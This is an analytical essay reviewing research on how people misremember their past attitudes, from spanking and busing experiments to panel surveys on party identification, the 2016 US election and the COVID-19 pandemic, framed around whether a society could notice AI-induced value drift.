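# Misremembered past attitudes and whether a society could notice AI changing its values

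## What it takes to notice a change in one's own values

People who change an attitude often fail to notice, because they remember the old attitude as closer to the new one than it was. Psychologists have documented this error since at least 1970. In a typical case, at the start of term, a psychology student rates the statement that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child 2 out of 9, which means she all but rejects it. Two months later she reads a long article arguing that spanking works, and she rates the same statement 4. When a researcher asks her to circle the number she chose at the start of term, she circles the 4, unaware that her view has changed.

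The student is invented, but *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports two experiments that put 245 real students through this procedure. Among those who read an article against their own view, the remembered answers were on average closer to the new answers than to the old ones. Wolfe told his university's news service that people whose beliefs have changed tend not to remember believing otherwise (*Do you remember changing your mind*, Grand Valley State University).

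Misremembering one's past opinion about spanking is a minor error. It would matter more if it extended to the standards by which people judge what is good, and if a whole population made it at once. AI systems make this a practical question, since very many people now consult the same few systems and read text they produce. If that changed what people value, would they notice?

### Attitudes, beliefs and values

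Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, meaning how favourably or unfavourably the person regards it. The target can be almost anything, such as a politician, a painting or a rule at work. Researchers usually measure an attitude by asking for a rating on a scale. A belief, as Wolfe and Williams use the word, is a claim about what is true. The student's rating of 2 out of 9 measures her belief about whether spanking works, which is separate from her attitude, or how she feels about spanking. Psychologists have found the same memory errors in both attitudes and beliefs.

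A value, such as honesty, equality or tradition, is broader than an attitude. It is a general standard by which a person judges many things as good, bad or important. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2023) explains that values hold across situations. Someone who values obedience applies it at work, at school and in sport, whereas an attitude usually concerns one specific action, object or situation. People also rank their values against each other. Going to church may serve tradition and conformity but conflict with pleasure and independence, and whether a person goes depends on which of these they consider more important.

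Value drift is a lasting change in the values of a person or a population, whether good or bad. A population that came to care more about strangers would have drifted too. AI-induced value drift is value drift caused by using AI systems or by living among what they produce.

People's values change, although people usually see their own as fixed. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reviews the evidence on value change. The values of people who moved from Poland to Britain adapted to the new country. After the global financial crisis, young Europeans came to care less about pleasure and more about security and tradition. Psychologists have also used self-persuasion exercises to make people care more about the welfare of those close to them, and the effect lasted for up to a month. Larger upheavals sometimes have less effect. Five or six years after the communist governments of Central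 and Eastern Europe fell, researchers found no significant effect on people's values. This evidence doesn't prove that people failed to notice their own values changing. But people who think their values are permanent could miss a change because they won't look for one.

Few experimenters measure values in this sense. Most ask instead for an attitude towards one policy or person, or for a moral judgement (a verdict on a particular act). Convenience explains much of this. Schwartz's main questionnaire has 56 items and the short version he proposed for the European survey has 20, while a single rating takes seconds. To study how people remember a change, a researcher must also produce the change first, which is easier where people have little at stake. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because they expected students without children to have no firm view on it.

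Asking about opinions is convenient, but several values can lie behind one opinion, and Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer a person's priorities from such answers. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. He also cites a widely used set of survey questions that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists". When researchers replaced its item about rising prices with one about creating jobs, the number of people in each group changed substantially, because the answers depended on the state of the economy.

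A person's attitude can also change without any change in their values. The student who changes their mind about spanking after reading new evidence may care about children exactly as much as before. Experiments of this kind therefore show how people remember their attitudes, which change more easily than values, and how far the results apply to values is still an open question. Values are more central to a person's sense of who they are, which could make an old value harder to forget.

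### Four things a person might know

Someone whose values have changed might know that they changed, by how much, what caused the change, and whether it was good. A person can easily know some of these things without the others. A woman who left the church at thirty knows that she changed, and roughly how much, but may be quite wrong about why.

The student in the opening case needs some trace of her earlier view, in her memory or on paper, to know that she changed at all. To know how much she changed, she needs that trace to be accurate. Knowing the cause is harder, because she would have to compare her present view with the one she would hold today if she had not read the article. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, define the effect of a piece of information on a person as the attitude held with it minus the attitude held without it, and nobody ever observes both.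 A perfect diary would give her the date and size of the change but not the cause, since she might have changed that autumn for some other reason.

Judging whether a change was good requires a standard. When an attitude changes, people can use their values as the standard. The student, for example, can ask whether her new view of spanking fits what she wants for children. But when a value changes, the person may be judging the change by the new value. Someone who has come to rank loyalty above fairness will tend to find that ranking sound. They might be right, since people also change their values by learning something, but their approval is weak evidence that they are.

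### How researchers test the memory of a change

In the basic design, researchers record a person's initial rating. After some influence, such as an article, a discussion or the passing of years, they ask for a current rating and then a recalled rating, which is what the person now says they answered at first. The current rating minus the initial one gives the real change, as far as a rating scale can capture it. The current rating minus the recalled one gives the change the person perceives. Recall bias is the pull of the current rating on the recalled one.

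Wolfe and Williams followed these steps closely. They invited students from a large pool who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, so that everyone started with a clear position, and waited between six and eleven weeks. They then randomly assigned each student to read an article for or against spanking. Afterward, the experimenter gave the student the original question on an otherwise blank sheet, collected the answer, and then gave out a second sheet asking for the answer from the start of term. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the order of the two questions and found no difference in either answer, which suggests that stating the new view first did not affect the memory of the old one. Because the articles were assigned at random, the experimenters also know what caused the change, whatever the students think caused it.

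Wolfe and Williams acknowledge that their design has a weakness, because a student who had never thought about spanking may have made up the first answer on the spot. Tormala and Rucker report that some psychologists think people construct attitudes afresh each time someone asks, although most hold that people store at least some of them in memory. If the student did make up the first answer, a wrong recalled rating shows that the student kept no record of it, rather than a distorted one, but the student is equally unable to notice the change.

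A cheaper method is to ask people whether they changed. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. After four women accused Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct when they were underage, one poll asked the state's voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 per cent said more likely. Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations increased support for Moore. They think these voters meant that they supported him anyway, and so reported their level of support instead of a change in it. When the researchers let some people state their level of support first, the exaggerated reports of change shrank substantially. Wolfe and Williams object that even a voter who tries to answer the question as asked has to remember the earlier view correctly.

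Graham and Coppock prefer to ask people for their present attitude and then for the attitude they would have had without the information. The answers come closer to the results of randomised experiments than answers to questions about change do. People asked about change also get the direction of an effect wrong far more often, a finding that still holds after the corrections in *Errata*, a later notice on the article. But answers to the preferred questions still depend on what people believe moved them, and Graham and Coppock found that people are sometimes wrong about that.

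### The hidden share

A simple formula makes the effect of recall bias easier to see. Treat the recalled rating as a blend of the initial rating and the current one, with a weight w on the current one:

recalled = (1 − w) × initial + w × current

Subtract this from the current rating, and what remains is

current − recalled = (1 − w) × (current − initial)

or, in words, perceived change = (1 − w) × real change. The weight w is the hidden share: the fraction of a real change that disappears because the recalled rating has moved toward the current one.

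Suppose a man rates a policy 3 on a nine-point scale, where 5 is neutral, and two years later rates it 7, a change of four points. The table shows the earlier rating he would remember, and how far he would think he had moved, for different shares of the change hidden by his memory.

| Hidden share (w) | Recalled rating | Perceived change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
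| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

At 0.75, the man remembers his earlier attitude as a 6. He went from opposing the policy to supporting it, but he believes he always supported it and now supports it a little more strongly.

The change disappears completely only when the hidden share is 1. Below that, some of it remains visible, but small changes are the hardest to notice. If w is 0.75, a real change of one point leaves a quarter of a point to perceive, which people can't mark on a scale of whole points. The share can also be negative, which means the person remembers more change than there was. Graham and Coppock cite studies in which people exaggerated how much their own personalities had improved.

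The averages that Wolfe and Williams report allow a rough estimate of the hidden share. They rescored the ratings so that 1 is the firmest version of a student's initial belief. On average, students who read an article against their view began at 2.23, moved to 4.02, and recalled having started at 3.58. Their views changed by 1.79 points and their recalled starting point was 1.35 points too high, so the hidden share is about 0.75. The second experiment gives almost the same figure.

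That estimate is probably somewhat high. Students whose article agreed with them also drifted towards the middle, from 2.06 to 2.48, and recalled exactly 2.48. The researchers had recruited people for their extreme answers, and some people who give an extreme answer once will give a milder one the next time even if nothing has influenced them. Subtracting that drift of 0.42 from both figures for the other group leaves a hidden share of about 0.68. This is an average, and a given student may have remembered perfectly or not at all. The formula covers only whether a person changed and by how much. It doesn't explain why the recalled rating moves, and it leaves out what caused the change and whether the person approves of it.

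### The argument that a society could not perceive the drift

These errors of memory are one part of a larger argument about whole societies. Suppose that AI systems changed a population's values, and its members had to detect the change using only what they remember, feel and judge, without dated evidence of their earlier views such as old survey answers or diaries.

1. People recall their past attitudes as close to their present ones.
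2. People explain and defend their new views as their own.
3. People do not notice the influence of AI systems as it happens.
4. These errors do not cancel across a population.
5. Nothing else available from the inside reveals the change.

Therefore, AI-induced value drift would go unperceived.

If people remember their past attitudes as closer to their current ones than they were, they underestimate how much they have changed, and if this error hides nearly all of the change, they may not notice that they changed at all. People who also defend their new views as their own have little cause to suspect that the views came from somewhere else, because they have good reasons for holding them. If they also miss the influence of AI systems as it happens, they lose their only chance to identify the cause without relying on memory.

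Extending the argument from individuals to a population requires their memory errors to lean in the same direction. If some people remembered too much change and others too little, the average could still be right. The broadest claim is that nothing else reveals the change. Supporting it requires ruling out every other sign a society might have, including disputes between people whose values changed and people whose values did not. The conclusion is conditional, so it doesn't depend on AI systems changing anyone's values, or on such a change being for the worse.

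## How present views shape the memory of past ones

The argument begins with the premise that people recall their past attitudes as close to their present ones. Different causes of this tendency would produce different errors. If people simply forget, their guesses about the past should scatter in every direction, but if they work out the old attitude from the new one, their errors will lean toward the new attitude.

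### Remembering as reconstruction

In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which people repeatedly reproduced the same stories and drawings. He concluded that what comes to mind first is often an attitude, and that the person then builds a memory that justifies it. *The Totalitarian Ego* (Greenwald, 1980) discusses later experiments alongside Bartlett's. Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people a road scene with a yield sign, then asked them a question that mentioned a stop sign. Some of them later said they had seen a stop sign. Baruch Fischhoff gave people general knowledge questions with the correct answers, and asked how likely they would have thought each answer was if they hadn't been told it. They greatly overestimated what they would have known.

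Nobody in the road sign experiment had a reason to prefer one sign to the other, so memory can err in a consistent direction without a motive. An old attitude is probably easier to reconstruct wrongly than a road scene. Ross (1989), in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories*, draws on a distinction between episodic memory, which holds events that people can date and place themselves in, and semantic memory, which holds undated general knowledge. Someone who marched in a demonstration may have an episodic memory of it, but choosing a 2 in an online questionnaire is unlikely to leave one. Wolfe and Williams point out that their students had no particular experience to recollect.

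### Ross's theory

Suppose an interviewer asks a man of sixty what he thought about prison sentences when he was thirty. On Ross's theory, he starts with his present view, which he can easily call to mind. He then infers his earlier view using an implicit theory, an assumption he has probably never put into words about whether such views change over time. If he assumes that his political views are steady, he will give his present view as his old one. If he assumes that people become stricter with age, he will remember having been more lenient, whether or not he was.

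The introduction to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* explains that, under the theory, people who assume they have stayed the same exaggerate how similar their past was to their present, while people who believe they should have changed exaggerate the difference.

Extending the formula for the hidden share makes the consequences easier to see. Call the change that a person's implicit theory leads them to assume the expected change. Someone with no memory at all of the initial rating would give the current rating minus the expected change. Someone with a partial memory would blend that figure with the initial rating, putting a weight w on the inference:

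recalled = (1 − w) × initial + w × (current − expected change)

Subtracting this from the current rating gives

perceived change = (1 − w) × real change + w × expected change

When the expected change is zero, this is the earlier formula and w is the hidden share. The table shows what people would perceive if w were 0.75.

| Case | Real change | Expected change | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|
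| Changed, assumes stability | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Did not change, assumes stability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not change, assumes improvement | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Changed as much as expected | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two of these people are exactly right about how much they changed, although their memories are as poor as everyone else's. An accurate recollection is therefore weak evidence of a good memory, because people also get the right answer when their assumption happens to be true.

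People's assumptions about their own values matter most for the larger argument. Steinert's review found that people usually see their values as fixed, so they expect almost no change. If that is right, people whose values had changed would notice little of the change.

A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any error unless researchers find out beforehand what people expect. Ross accepted that people apply these assumptions only under certain conditions, but according to *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, he did not explore what those conditions are. A person might assume that their political views stayed the same when asked one question and that they developed when asked another.

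### People who expect to have improved

In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested a case in which people expect to change. They randomly assigned students who had signed up for a study skills programme either to attend it or to go on a waiting list. All the students rated their own study skills before the programme began. When it ended, the researchers asked both groups to recall those ratings as accurately as they could.

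The students who had attended remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. The attendees also reported more improvement, expected better exam results, and months later remembered better grades than they had received. Their real grades were no better than those of the students on the waiting list.

These students saw improvement because they remembered their earlier ratings as lower than they had been. A simple pull of the current rating on the remembered one can't explain this, because the error widened the gap between the two. It is easily explained if the students assumed that courses work, or if they wanted this one to have worked because they had given up their time for it. Four years earlier, Greenwald had described people inventing improvement in themselves, and compared it to a "new, improved" product that differs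 from the old one mainly in its packaging.

Studying people who believe they have declined would help distinguish the effect of expecting a change from the effect of wanting one. On Ross's theory, someone who thinks memory fades with age should remember her younger memory as better than it was, even though she doesn't want it to have got worse. Self-flattery would not lead her to make this error.

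People also report changes of opinion that did not happen. When psychologists give people arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and ask whether their views have shifted, many say they now hold their original view more strongly. Ratings taken before and after the reading tend not to show this change. Wolfe and Williams, who review these studies, suggest that some people misreport because they are poorly aware of their own attitudes. Readers would make this mistake if they assumed that thinking about an issue had strengthened their convictions.

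### An argument about school busing

In the best-known experiment on the subject, published in 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues. One was busing, which meant sending pupils by bus to schools outside their neighbourhood to make schools racially mixed. A couple of weeks later the students discussed busing in small groups with others who shared their view. The researchers had planted an accomplice in every group, prepared with strong arguments for the other side. A control group had no discussion.

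The accomplices were persuasive, and students on both sides moved towards the opposite view. According to Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students who had opposed busing later remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been, and those who had supported it remembered being against it. The control group recalled its original opinions correctly. The students who had changed their minds said that the discussion had not significantly changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them.

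Dean goes too far in taking the control group's accuracy as proof that the errors had nothing to do with forgetting. The students in that group still held their original opinions, so a student who remembered nothing and reported her present view would have been right. The comparison does rule out two weeks of ordinary forgetting, with guesses in every direction, as the source of the errors, but it can't show that anyone in either group had any memory of their earlier opinion.

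Ross later explained the result by saying that the students looked to their new opinion, assumed they had always held it, and reported it as their old one. Goethals and Reckman thought that people distort their memories because inconsistency is uncomfortable.

### Two experiments on spanking

Wolfe and Williams replaced the accomplice with an article so that every student who read it got the same arguments. Their first experiment had 128 students. At the start of term, 72 believed that spanking was effective and 56 did not. There were two articles, each a little under 2,000 words. The one in favour of spanking criticised the studies that had found it harmful and described bad effects of Sweden's national ban. The one against it described long-term harms and called some of the claims about Sweden misleading.

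The students read the article on a screen, one sentence at a time. They then judged whether each of 60 sentences had appeared in the article, and answered written questions about its content. After these tasks, they rated their belief and recalled their earlier rating.

The students did poorly on the written questions, and Wolfe and Williams worried that the test was too crude to show who had understood the article. In the second experiment, they gave 117 new students the article on paper and told them to read it as they would for an exam, taking notes if they liked. The students then listed as much evidence from the article as they could for and against spanking.

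The table gives the average ratings from both experiments. As before, 1 is the firmest version of the student's initial belief, so higher numbers mean milder or reversed beliefs. The last two columns show how far the current and recalled ratings were from the initial one.

| Group | Initial | Current | Recalled | Real change | Recall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
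| First experiment, agreeing article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Second experiment, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 1.30 |
| Second experiment, agreeing article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

In both experiments, students who read the article opposing their own view thought they had moved by 0.44 of a point on average. About 75 per cent of their actual change went unnoticed.

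### Regression to the mean

Readers given an article that agreed with them became slightly milder in their views in both experiments, although the shift in the second was small enough to be chance. Such an article should strengthen readers' views if it affects them at all, so the likely reason is regression to the mean, in which people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again.

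A student's answer varies a little from day to day. One who would normally circle a 4 may circle a 3 on the day of the questionnaire and be invited, while another who would normally circle a 3 may circle a 4 and not be. The invited group therefore contains too many students whose answers were more extreme than usual that day. When they answer again weeks later, their average moves back towards the middle, even if nobody has changed their mind.

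Subtracting this slide brought the hidden share in the first experiment down to about 68 per cent. The same correction in the second experiment gives 0.88 divided by 1.42, or 62 per cent. The true figures may be slightly lower, because the agreeing article may have strengthened some beliefs and masked part of the slide.

Regression to the mean also makes the initial rating a less reliable standard. In the first experiment, the students who read the agreeing article recalled an average rating of 2.48, but their recorded average was 2.06. If 2.48 was closer to what they usually thought, their memory was a better guide to their earlier belief than the questionnaire was.

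Students who changed more also misremembered more. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, takes this as a sign that they used their current belief to work out the old one. They may well have, but the pattern would appear to some extent even if they had not, because researchers measure both the change and the recall error against the same initial rating. A student who circled a 1 by chance, when she would normally have circled a 3, will seem to have both changed and misremembered a lot. Comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, because such chance answers are equally common in each group.

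Students who were better at recognising the article's sentences or answering questions about it did not recall their old belief more accurately, and the evidence lists in the second experiment did not predict accuracy either. Most of the correlations were close to zero, and the largest were about 0.19. With about sixty students in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a weak relationship, and Wolfe and Williams urge caution about a finding of no effect. Still, students who had studied the article closely seemed no more aware than the others of how it had affected their beliefs.

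### Rival explanations

If the students assumed that their views had stayed the same, that would explain both the busing and the spanking results, but nobody asked them whether they did. Other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

Greenwald compares the self to a historian in a totalitarian state, who rewrites the records to suit the present government. He argues that people see themselves as more central to events than they are, take credit for successes but not for failures, and resist changing what they already think. Rewriting memory is part of that resistance, because it lets people learn from their mistakes without noticing that they have changed their minds, and so still feel that they were right all along. As evidence, he cites Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell's finding that students who wrote an essay against their own opinion then misremembered that opinion. He likens the students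 to politicians who claim they always supported a policy once it has proved wise.

On this account, the errors protect a person's whole organisation of knowledge, much as scientists protect a successful theory by discounting awkward results. The errors should therefore be larger when more is at stake for the person. Greenwald found some support in studies of persuasion, where people committed to a position resist arguments against it more strongly, but he had no such evidence for memory. The busing experiment used an issue that mattered to the students and included no trivial issue for comparison.

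Forgetting explains why people have to guess at their old attitudes, but not why their guesses err in a particular direction. If the students in the spanking study had only forgotten their ratings, the two groups should have made similar errors, since they had started out equally extreme and waited equally long. But the group that read the opposing article erred about three times as much. Forgetting must still play some part, because someone who clearly remembers an old rating has no need to infer it.

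Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already at hand and adjust it too little. It could affect most of these experiments, because people have just written down their current rating when the researcher asks for the old one. In *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014) tested whether stating the current belief first affects recall. Their study seems to be the follow-up that Wolfe and Williams mention in their article. Students read an article that opposed their view on whether violent television causes real violence. One group stated its current belief and then recalled the old one, and another group did the reverse.

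Students who recalled their initial beliefs first were no more accurate. Their beliefs had changed by 2.73 points and their recall error was 1.98, compared with 2.51 and 1.47 for students who stated their current beliefs first. In both groups, students' current beliefs predicted what they recalled, while their actual initial beliefs did not. Students who recall first could still be silently anchoring on their current beliefs before stating them, which would be very hard to distinguish from assuming that their beliefs never changed.

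In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, participants whose ratings had changed recalled earlier scores that were closer to their current ones than to the originals. This held for every factor on the questionnaire. The researchers interpret the result as anchoring, but here too, it would be equally expected if people assumed their ratings had stayed the same. The study also shows that the error extends to people's ratings of their own working lives, where it could affect decisions about how they work.

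People may also want to appear consistent, to themselves or to the researcher. Goethals and Reckman offer a version of this explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which people may relieve by changing one of them. Hessler and colleagues repeat Ross and Conway's objection that a person has to notice a change before it can cause discomfort, and these people do not appear to notice. The students also have little reason to appear consistent to impress the researcher, because they believe the researcher is testing their memory, so they would look good by giving the right number.

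The wish for consistency may affect how people report their current views rather than how they remember past ones. In a third group of the television experiment, an experimenter read students their old answer aloud before they stated their current belief. These students reported a change of only 1.72 points, about a point less than the group that recalled first. They did not have to remember their old answer, so the smaller change came from their current rating moving towards it. Hessler and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to seem consistent in front of an experimenter, but accept that they may simply have found the old answer hard to ignore as a piece of information. The researchers expect the effect to be smaller if people state their views anonymously.

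These explanations are compatible, as Wolfe and Williams say of two of them, and more than one may apply to the same person. Some changes to the basic design would still help to tell them apart.

| What researchers could do | Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people beforehand whether they expect their view to change | Errors follow each person's expectation | An implicit theory |
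| Compare issues people care about with trivial ones | Errors are larger on the issues they care about | Greenwald's self-protecting ego |
| Use topics on which people expect to have changed | Errors still lean towards the current rating | Anchoring |
| Pay for accuracy and let people answer in private | Errors shrink | The wish to appear consistent |
| Test after different delays with no attempt to persuade | Errors grow with time and lean in no direction | Forgetting |

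The study-skills experiment is close to the test of anchoring, and its result went against anchoring. Hessler and colleagues did not claim to have run the other tests.

### When people remember well

The experiments suggest that people describe their past attitudes accurately when those attitudes have not changed, or have changed about as much as people assume. Neither case is much help in detecting an unexpected change.

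Better interviewing helps a little, but the limits of memory restrict how much any technique can improve people's reports about their own past. Schwarz (2007), a survey researcher and not the values researcher Schwartz, reviews research on these reports. Some errors shrink when interviewers use an event history calendar, a chart on which people place the events they are trying to recall among others from their own lives.

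The television experiment gives an idea of those limits. The students also recalled their earlier ratings of three topics they had not read about, including spanking and social media. An experimenter had read those ratings back to them beforehand, but their recollections were still wrong by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 of a point. These averages seem to ignore the direction of the error. Some of the error may be carelessness. The paper's tables also disagree slightly about the averages for the main topic, so none of its figures is exact. But people evidently remember a number from an old questionnaire very poorly, even when they have just heard it.

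Hessler and colleagues found that students with smaller recall errors were more interested in reading further articles about television violence, whichever side the titles took. The correlation was weak, at 0.26, and how much a student had actually changed made no difference. The researchers think that people who know that reading changes their minds may be more willing to read. It could also be that curious people pay more attention to what they think.

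Whether people better remember the attitudes they care more about is the hardest question here, and the one that matters most for values. Jarrett expects that the findings would be different for extreme or deeply held beliefs, and Dean thinks people would more easily recall attitudes that are long-held and emotional. But extreme beliefs are not always deeply held. The students in the spanking study all started near the ends of the scale, so the error does occur with extreme answers. Most of them had probably never had to act on their beliefs, though, so they may not have held them deeply.

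Someone who gives up a religion has years of services, friendships and arguments to remember, so she would find it hard to conclude that she never believed. These memories should make her rely less on her present views to infer her past ones. But Greenwald's account suggests that her memory could be less accurate when a belief matters more, because she has more reason to see herself as having been right about it. A gradual change would make that temptation harder to resist, because it leaves no single event to remember. She might remember the services accurately and still be wrong about how much she believed at the time.

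## Misremembered attitudes in elections and the pandemic

The students in the spanking experiments had to remember an answer for a few weeks, on a subject few of them had thought about. Values matter more to people and usually change over years, so evidence from longer periods and weightier subjects is more useful for judging whether a society could notice its values drifting. Political scientists have some of this evidence because they have interviewed the same people repeatedly over decades, and can compare what someone remembers thinking with what that person said at the time.

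### Opinions and party loyalties over a decade

In 1965 the political scientist M. Kent Jennings began interviewing 1,669 final-year students from 97 American high schools, along with their parents. He and his colleagues interviewed them again in 1973 and 1982. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) compared the opinions people gave in 1973 with their 1982 recollections of those opinions. On the whole, the recollections were closer to what they thought in 1982 than to what they had said in 1973. No researcher had tried to change their views with an accomplice or an article, so the result is closer to ordinary life than the busing experiment, but nobody knows what did change them.

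Americans' sense of belonging to a party is among their most stable political attitudes, so it ought to be one of the easiest to remember. Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979), in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, tested this on people interviewed in 1972, 1974 and 1976. Each time, interviewers asked people whether they thought of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents, whether they had ever thought otherwise, and when they had changed. The researchers used each person's 1976 answers to infer their 1972 party identification, then compared it with what they had said in 1972.

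At least 19 per cent of people misremembered their 1972 party identification. The questions were ambiguous for people who only leaned towards a party, and after allowing for this the researchers put the likely error rate at 25 to 30 per cent. People who were very interested in politics also made large errors. Among those whose answers were unambiguous, 22.4 per cent had changed their identification in the four years, but only 3.6 per cent remembered a change, so at most about one in six of those who had changed remembered it.

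Just over half of the people interviewed also contradicted themselves somewhere in the three rounds, often only about the year of a change, but a quarter contradicted themselves about whether they had ever changed. Of those who reported in 1972 that they had changed at some point in their lives, 91 per cent gave conflicting information two or four years later, so people who notice a change can evidently lose track of it.

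*Recalling Attitudes* (Smith, 1982) tests how people recall their attitudes after ten years. In 1982, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults, asked people for their views on communism, school busing and laws against interracial marriage, and then asked what they had thought in 1972. These were not the people interviewed in the early 1970s, so Smith could not check any individual's memory. Instead, he compared the group's recollections with the answers an earlier sample gave in 1972 or 1973, weighting people by year of birth so that the two groups matched.

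The recollections about busing closely matched the 1972 survey, but overall opinion on busing had barely changed, so people who reported their present view would have produced roughly the right total. On the other two subjects, people remembered changes that had not happened. In 1972, 39.3 per cent of white Americans favoured laws against interracial marriage. Ten years later the figure for the same generations was 40.5 per cent, yet 47 per cent recalled having favoured such laws. The share of people who recalled thinking communism the worst form of government was 26.5 percentage points too high. Smith suggests that they may have had the McCarthy era in mind, rather than the early 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union were warmer.

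Most people still reported no change. On interracial marriage, 93 per cent gave the same answer for 1972 as for 1982. The false change in the overall result came from the other 7 per cent, nearly all of whom must have remembered moving in the same direction. Smith thinks some people guess their old attitude from what they know about changes in national opinion, which is close to Ross's theory. Someone who believes the country has become more tolerant may assume that she has too.

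### Ross Perot's supporters and the 2016 election

Voters often end up supporting a politician they recently opposed, which gives them a reason to forget their opposition. In 1992 Ross Perot, an independent candidate for president, dropped out of the race and re-entered it several months later. The psychologist Linda Levine followed his supporters through the campaign and published her results in 1997. Supporters who rejected Perot when he withdrew but voted for him in the end remembered being less angry at his withdrawal than they had been. Those who never returned to him remembered their anger accurately, but as with the control group in the busing experiment, this proves little about their memory.

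*From Primary to Presidency*, a study of the 2016 American election, cites Levine's work and extends the test to a whole campaign. The researchers recruited 602 Americans online in May 2016. They surveyed 414 of them again just before the November vote, and 329 in January 2017. Each time, people rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders from 0 to 100. In the later surveys, they also tried to recall their ratings from the previous one.

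Democrats who had wanted someone other than Clinton as their candidate rated her 42 on average in May and 51 in the autumn, but they recalled their May rating as 47. Before rounding, their opinion of her had risen by 8.5 points and they were aware of 3.6 of those points, so the hidden share was 0.57.

Averages can conceal people who moved in opposite directions, so the researchers also used regression to find how much weight to give the old and current ratings when predicting the recalled one. Dividing the weight on the current rating by the sum of the two weights gives a rough hidden share for each candidate.

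| Candidate | Weight on the May rating | Weight on the autumn rating | Approximate hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Clinton | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Sanders | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Cruz | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The error was about as large here as in the spanking experiments, where the corrected figures were 0.62 and 0.68, although the gap was nearly six months and the subject was a presidential election. Republicans who had wanted someone other than Trump did not fit the pattern. They rated him 38 in both surveys but recalled having rated him 43.

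People remembered whom they had backed much better than how they had felt. About nine in ten Democrats remembered correctly whether they had supported Clinton in the primaries, the contests in which each party chooses its candidate. Republicans did somewhat worse. A quarter of those who had supported someone else recalled supporting Trump, while 13 per cent of his supporters recalled supporting someone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Backing a candidate is something people do and talk about, so it is probably easier to remember than a feeling rated out of 100.

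In January the researchers explained how present attitudes can distort the memory of past ones and asked people whether this might have happened to them. The researchers counted only 24 per cent of the 326 replies as allowing the possibility, including replies of "I have no idea." One person whose rating of a candidate had moved by more than 30 points replied, "I feel the same way now as then."

The figure probably overstates how many people denied that they might be biased. The researchers counted a reply as a no if it didn't mention memory, and the two people who sorted the replies agreed on only 85 per cent of them. Some of the people who said no were presumably right, because their views hadn't changed. Still, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The more confident people were about their memory, the more closely their recollections followed their current ratings, though the effect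 was small. People who accepted that they might be biased were influenced a little less by their current ratings when they recalled May, but no less than anyone else when they recalled the autumn.

People can also misremember the datable events they might use to work out an old attitude. The autumn survey included 18 short news items about Trump and Clinton, six of which the researchers had invented. Among Trump's primary supporters, 65 per cent claimed to remember at least one invented event, compared with between 23 and 39 per cent among Democrats, independents and Republicans who had not supported him in the primaries. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to "remember" the inventions that suited their side, such as Clinton embezzling campaign funds, but Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to remember the ones that suited theirs.

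### Remembering the pandemic

*Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reports four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries. Only three of these, with 5,655 people in Germany and Austria, test what individuals remember of their own answers. The team had an advantage because some of its members had been surveying Germans about their fears, trust and precautions since 2020.

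In late 2022 the researchers returned to 1,644 German adults who had answered their questions in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. People rated how likely they were to catch the virus, how bad the illness would be, how much they trusted the government and scientists, how often they wore a mask, and whether the official measures were exaggerated. They then tried to recall their earlier answers to the same questions. To help them, the researchers described the state of the pandemic at the time of those answers and showed them a graph of cases.

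People rated the likelihood of infection from 1 to 7. In the regression predicting the rating they recalled, the present rating had a weight of 0.74 and the actual past rating had a weight of 0.16. If two people gave the same rating in 2020 but one now rates the risk a point higher, that person will tend to recall a rating about three quarters of a point higher. If they agree now but were a point apart in 2020, their recalled ratings will tend to differ by only about a sixth of a point.

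The estimated weight on the past rating, 0.16, was too small to distinguish from zero, but neither it nor the weight of 0.74 on the present rating is precise. With standard errors of about 0.2, the true weight on the past could be as high as 0.57 and the weight on the present as low as 0.35. The regression also allows the weights to vary with people's vaccination status and how much it mattered to them, so these estimates describe a baseline case, not the average German. They are good evidence that present views shaped what people recalled, but weak evidence that the earlier answers had no influence.

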